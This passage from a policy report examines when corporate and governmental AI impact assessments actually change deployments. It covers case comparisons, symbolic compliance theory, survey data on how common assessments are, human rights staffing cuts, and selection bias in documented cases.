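| US federal agencies | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | ? | Partly | Partly | No stop traced to an assessment |

Every review that ended in a refusal or withdrawal was free to recommend one, and in all of them except Axon's, someone involved could impose it. This is partly true by definition, because a company can't refuse a product unless somebody has the power to refuse it. Nimbus and the US agencies are more informative, because the power existed there and nobody is known to have used it. They suggest that the power to refuse is close to necessary for a refusal, but far from sufficient.

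Early reviews are also more often followed by real change, but there are exceptions. Google received advice on Nimbus before it bid, and that advice did not lead to real change. Microsoft's inquiry and the TikTok case both began after launch and still ended in withdrawals, but both involved strong outside pressure, from a newspaper in Microsoft's case and a regulator in TikTok's. A late review probably needs such pressure more than an early one does, because someone has to give the company a stronger reason to stop than to continue.

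Test data had its clearest effect in Amsterdam, where the pilot's results turned officials against a model they had wanted to work. Google's committee refused credit scoring without running the software, by reasoning about what it would learn. Reviewers who already suspect a product can therefore do without test data, but data may be the only thing that changes the minds of those who favor it.

How much a company publishes about its follow-up to a review is a poor guide to how much the review changed. Meta published the most and made moderate changes, while Google and Microsoft rejected whole products in reviews that outsiders know about mainly from interviews. Published follow-up still matters because it lets outsiders find problems, such as comments on Instagram going unfiltered even though Meta had described its Hebrew classifier as "complete".

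Consulting affected people does not predict the outcome well either. Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients and removed some of the data they had complained about, but overruled their main objection. Consultation may improve the list of harms more than it affects whether the product goes ahead.

Penalties have a mixed record. The Commission's threat to suspend TikTok's programme worked quickly, while US agencies had several ways around the rule against using unassessed AI. In the EU case, an outside body could reject the company's own judgement.

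Cost may explain as much as any of the eight marks, though it is not one of them. The celebrity tool's limits and the end of TikTok's programme cost the companies little, whereas Nimbus was a large contract. The main exception is the credit-scoring refusal, in which Google turned down a potentially huge market. With so few cases, chosen because somebody documented them, nobody can reliably separate the effect of cost from the effects of authority or timing.

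### Procedures as proof of compliance

The danger of relying on procedures has a longer history in employment law. Since the Civil Rights Act of 1964, almost every large American employer has adopted an anti-discrimination policy, but women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. In *Working Law*, Lauren Edelman attributes this partly to the way companies and courts influence each other.

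In her theory of symbolic compliance, the law forbids discrimination in broad and ambiguous terms, so managers have to work out what compliance means. They create policies, diversity programmes and complaint offices that suit the way their company already works. As more employers copy these structures, they come to look like the normal way to obey the law. Judges then treat their existence as evidence that an employer does not discriminate, often without examining whether they work, so the companies that the law was meant to control help to define what it requires.

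Hetzler's review of *Working Law* quotes Edelman calling diversity programmes "little more than cosmetic compliance", which can exist alongside discriminatory practices. The legal scholar Ingrid Landau has raised the problem of cosmetic compliance in human rights due diligence.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that companies will adopt a standard assessment form, consultants will sell help with completing it, and regulators will eventually accept a completed form as proof of care. Some of this is already visible. Alphabet's board, for example, cited its existing oversight when it opposed a report on the company's due diligence. The EU's official template could have a similar effect, because a busy regulator can check that a city has filled in every box much faster than it can check whether the answers are true.

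The last step is not inevitable, since the Commission did not treat TikTok's own risk analysis as proof of diligence. The difference between employment discrimination and AI could also matter, because a judge in a discrimination case usually looks back at one employer's decision, whereas the Commission can demand a platform's assessments and investigate while the product is still on sale.

### What a weak procedure can build

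Defenders of assessments reply that even a weak procedure can build up staff, records and bargaining power that people can use later. Some scholars who take Edelman's theory seriously accept part of this. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on her book, argues that managers' reinterpretation of the law "is not always detrimental".

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that awareness of responsible AI has grown and the work has become more professional and routine, but many practitioners still lack training and support from their organisations. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, though they criticise the industry. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so this research is much better evidence of how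 people work than of whether their work changed a product.

Wairimu and colleagues describe a Dutch privacy adviser who assesses a cloud service once on behalf of many organisations, then uses the findings to negotiate with the provider. The adviser described using this institutional bargaining power to win audit rights, so that independent auditors could check whether the provider was deleting data on time. A small municipality would struggle to obtain those rights alone. Other interviewees valued the assessments because they showed managers what was happening inside a large organisation.

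Two of the documented cases are also consistent with this. Microsoft says its 2018 assessment helped shape its later product reviews. The duty to assess gave the Commission grounds to act quickly against TikTok.

An assessment procedure is easiest to defend when it produces a specific record that a court, a journalist or a city's own council can use against the organisation. An entry such as "some risk of bias" takes up staff time but is too vague to be of much use to any of them.

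### How common assessments are

The two main counts appear to conflict. The World Benchmarking Alliance found no proof of comprehensive HRIAs at any of the 200 technology companies it examined. A much larger study found that 7% of companies report HRIAs of their AI.

The 7% figure comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 large companies in 11 sectors. The publishers call it a survey, but most of the information came from public documents. A language model extracted only explicit statements from companies' annual reports, policies and web pages, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could also correct or add to their results, and the report's acknowledgements list 14 that shared their practices. So 7% of the companies say publicly that they do such assessments, but the share that do them could be higher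 or lower.

The report is also unclear about what the 7% is a share of. Its summary says that 72% of companies report no AI impact assessment of any kind, then introduces the 7% with the words "Of the companies that do". That would be 7% of the 836 companies that report some assessment, or about 59. But the detailed chapters give it as a share of all 2,972 companies, or about 208. The larger number is more likely to be right. The summary introduces the 11% figure for environmental assessments in the same way, but a later chapter says that about eight in nine companies report no environmental assessment, which fits only if the 11% is a share of the whole sample.

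The two studies differ mainly in what they count. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO count a company if it says it carries out human rights impact assessments. The Alliance wanted proof, and found that companies claiming to do them rarely disclosed the scope, the groups affected, the AI functions covered or the results.

The published assessments do not contradict the Alliance's finding, because each covers only part of a company's AI: one minor Google tool, Meta's moderation in one conflict, and the services Microsoft licenses to US police and immigration agencies.

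The larger study also gives some idea of how rare the marks of a substantive review are, at least in public documents:

| What the company reports | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A data protection impact assessment | 18% |
| Ability to trace a system's ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
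| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| An outside advisory board on AI ethics | 0.8% |

Board oversight is by far the most common measure and the easiest to announce. Of the 836 companies that report some kind of assessment, only 28.7% also report a policy on human oversight. The rest may have such a policy and not mention it. If they have none, their assessors could find a serious problem in a system already in use and have no clear rule on who should step in.

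In early 2025, only five of 26 privacy professionals said they had carried out the EU's new fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). One of the 26 pointed out that a deployer must do the assessment but may be unable to fix a system that belongs to a much more powerful provider.

### Fewer people to do the work

Some of the staff who would carry out or follow up these assessments have lost their jobs. In April 2026 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked 54 leading US companies in technology and four other industries about their human rights teams. Only 13 replied. Five had cut staff since November 2024, four had kept the same number and four had added some. Three had cut their budgets, one of them by 40%.

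The Centre also surveyed 85 people around the world who had left or lost a human rights job. Of the 11 who had worked for US companies, eight said their former employer had cut its human rights staff by more than a fifth. Another 26 had left consultancies, and several of them said demand was disappearing. This could directly affect assessments, since companies often hire consultancies to do them.

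Neither survey can establish how widespread the cuts are. Companies that had made deep cuts may have been less willing to reply, and the survey of individuals covered only people who had left a job. The respondents also came from many industries. Headcount itself is an imperfect measure. One company told the Centre that its engineers and operations staff also watch for human rights risks.

The change in the kind of work may matter more than the number of jobs. Several respondents said their employers had moved from ambitious programmes to minimum compliance, or had put lawyers in charge of human rights work. A person laid off by a US technology company described the change as "More compliance, less 'go beyond'". A compliance team would still complete an assessment that the law requires, but would be less likely to propose a voluntary study of military customers that might produce unwelcome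 findings.

### Cases that outsiders never see

The documented cases are a biased sample. Companies tend to publish flattering assessments, and products dropped early often leave no public record. Leaks tend to expose failures, because employees have more reason to contact a journalist about a warning that executives ignored than about one they followed.

Suppose companies carry out 100 assessments. Twenty lead them to drop a product early, 30 lead to limits or design changes, and 50 change nothing. The companies publish five of the 30, and journalists obtain two of the 50. The public then knows of five assessments that led to changes and two that did not, but has never heard of the 20 abandoned products. The same seven cases could also come from 100 assessments of which only five changed anything, if the companies published all five. An outsider could not tell whether half of the assessments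 had an effect or only a twentieth.

The cases in the table can therefore show that an assessment is able to change a deployment, and how, but not how often this happens. Publishing more cases would not solve this if companies kept choosing which ones to publish.

Interviews avoid some of this secrecy but have their own selection problem. Wairimu and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so the sample probably overrepresents committed professionals. Their list of questions included the most relevant one here, whether an assessment had led to changes in the system, but the published results do not include a count of the answers.

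A reliable estimate would need a list of every review an organisation started, including those that ended with an abandoned product. The EU's public database is unlikely to provide one, because it will record the high-risk systems that public authorities use, and a system that a city rejected after its FRIA would probably never appear. Microsoft is better placed to provide one, because it already counts the sensitive uses its staff submit for review. It could publish how many it refused, restricted or delayed without naming customers.
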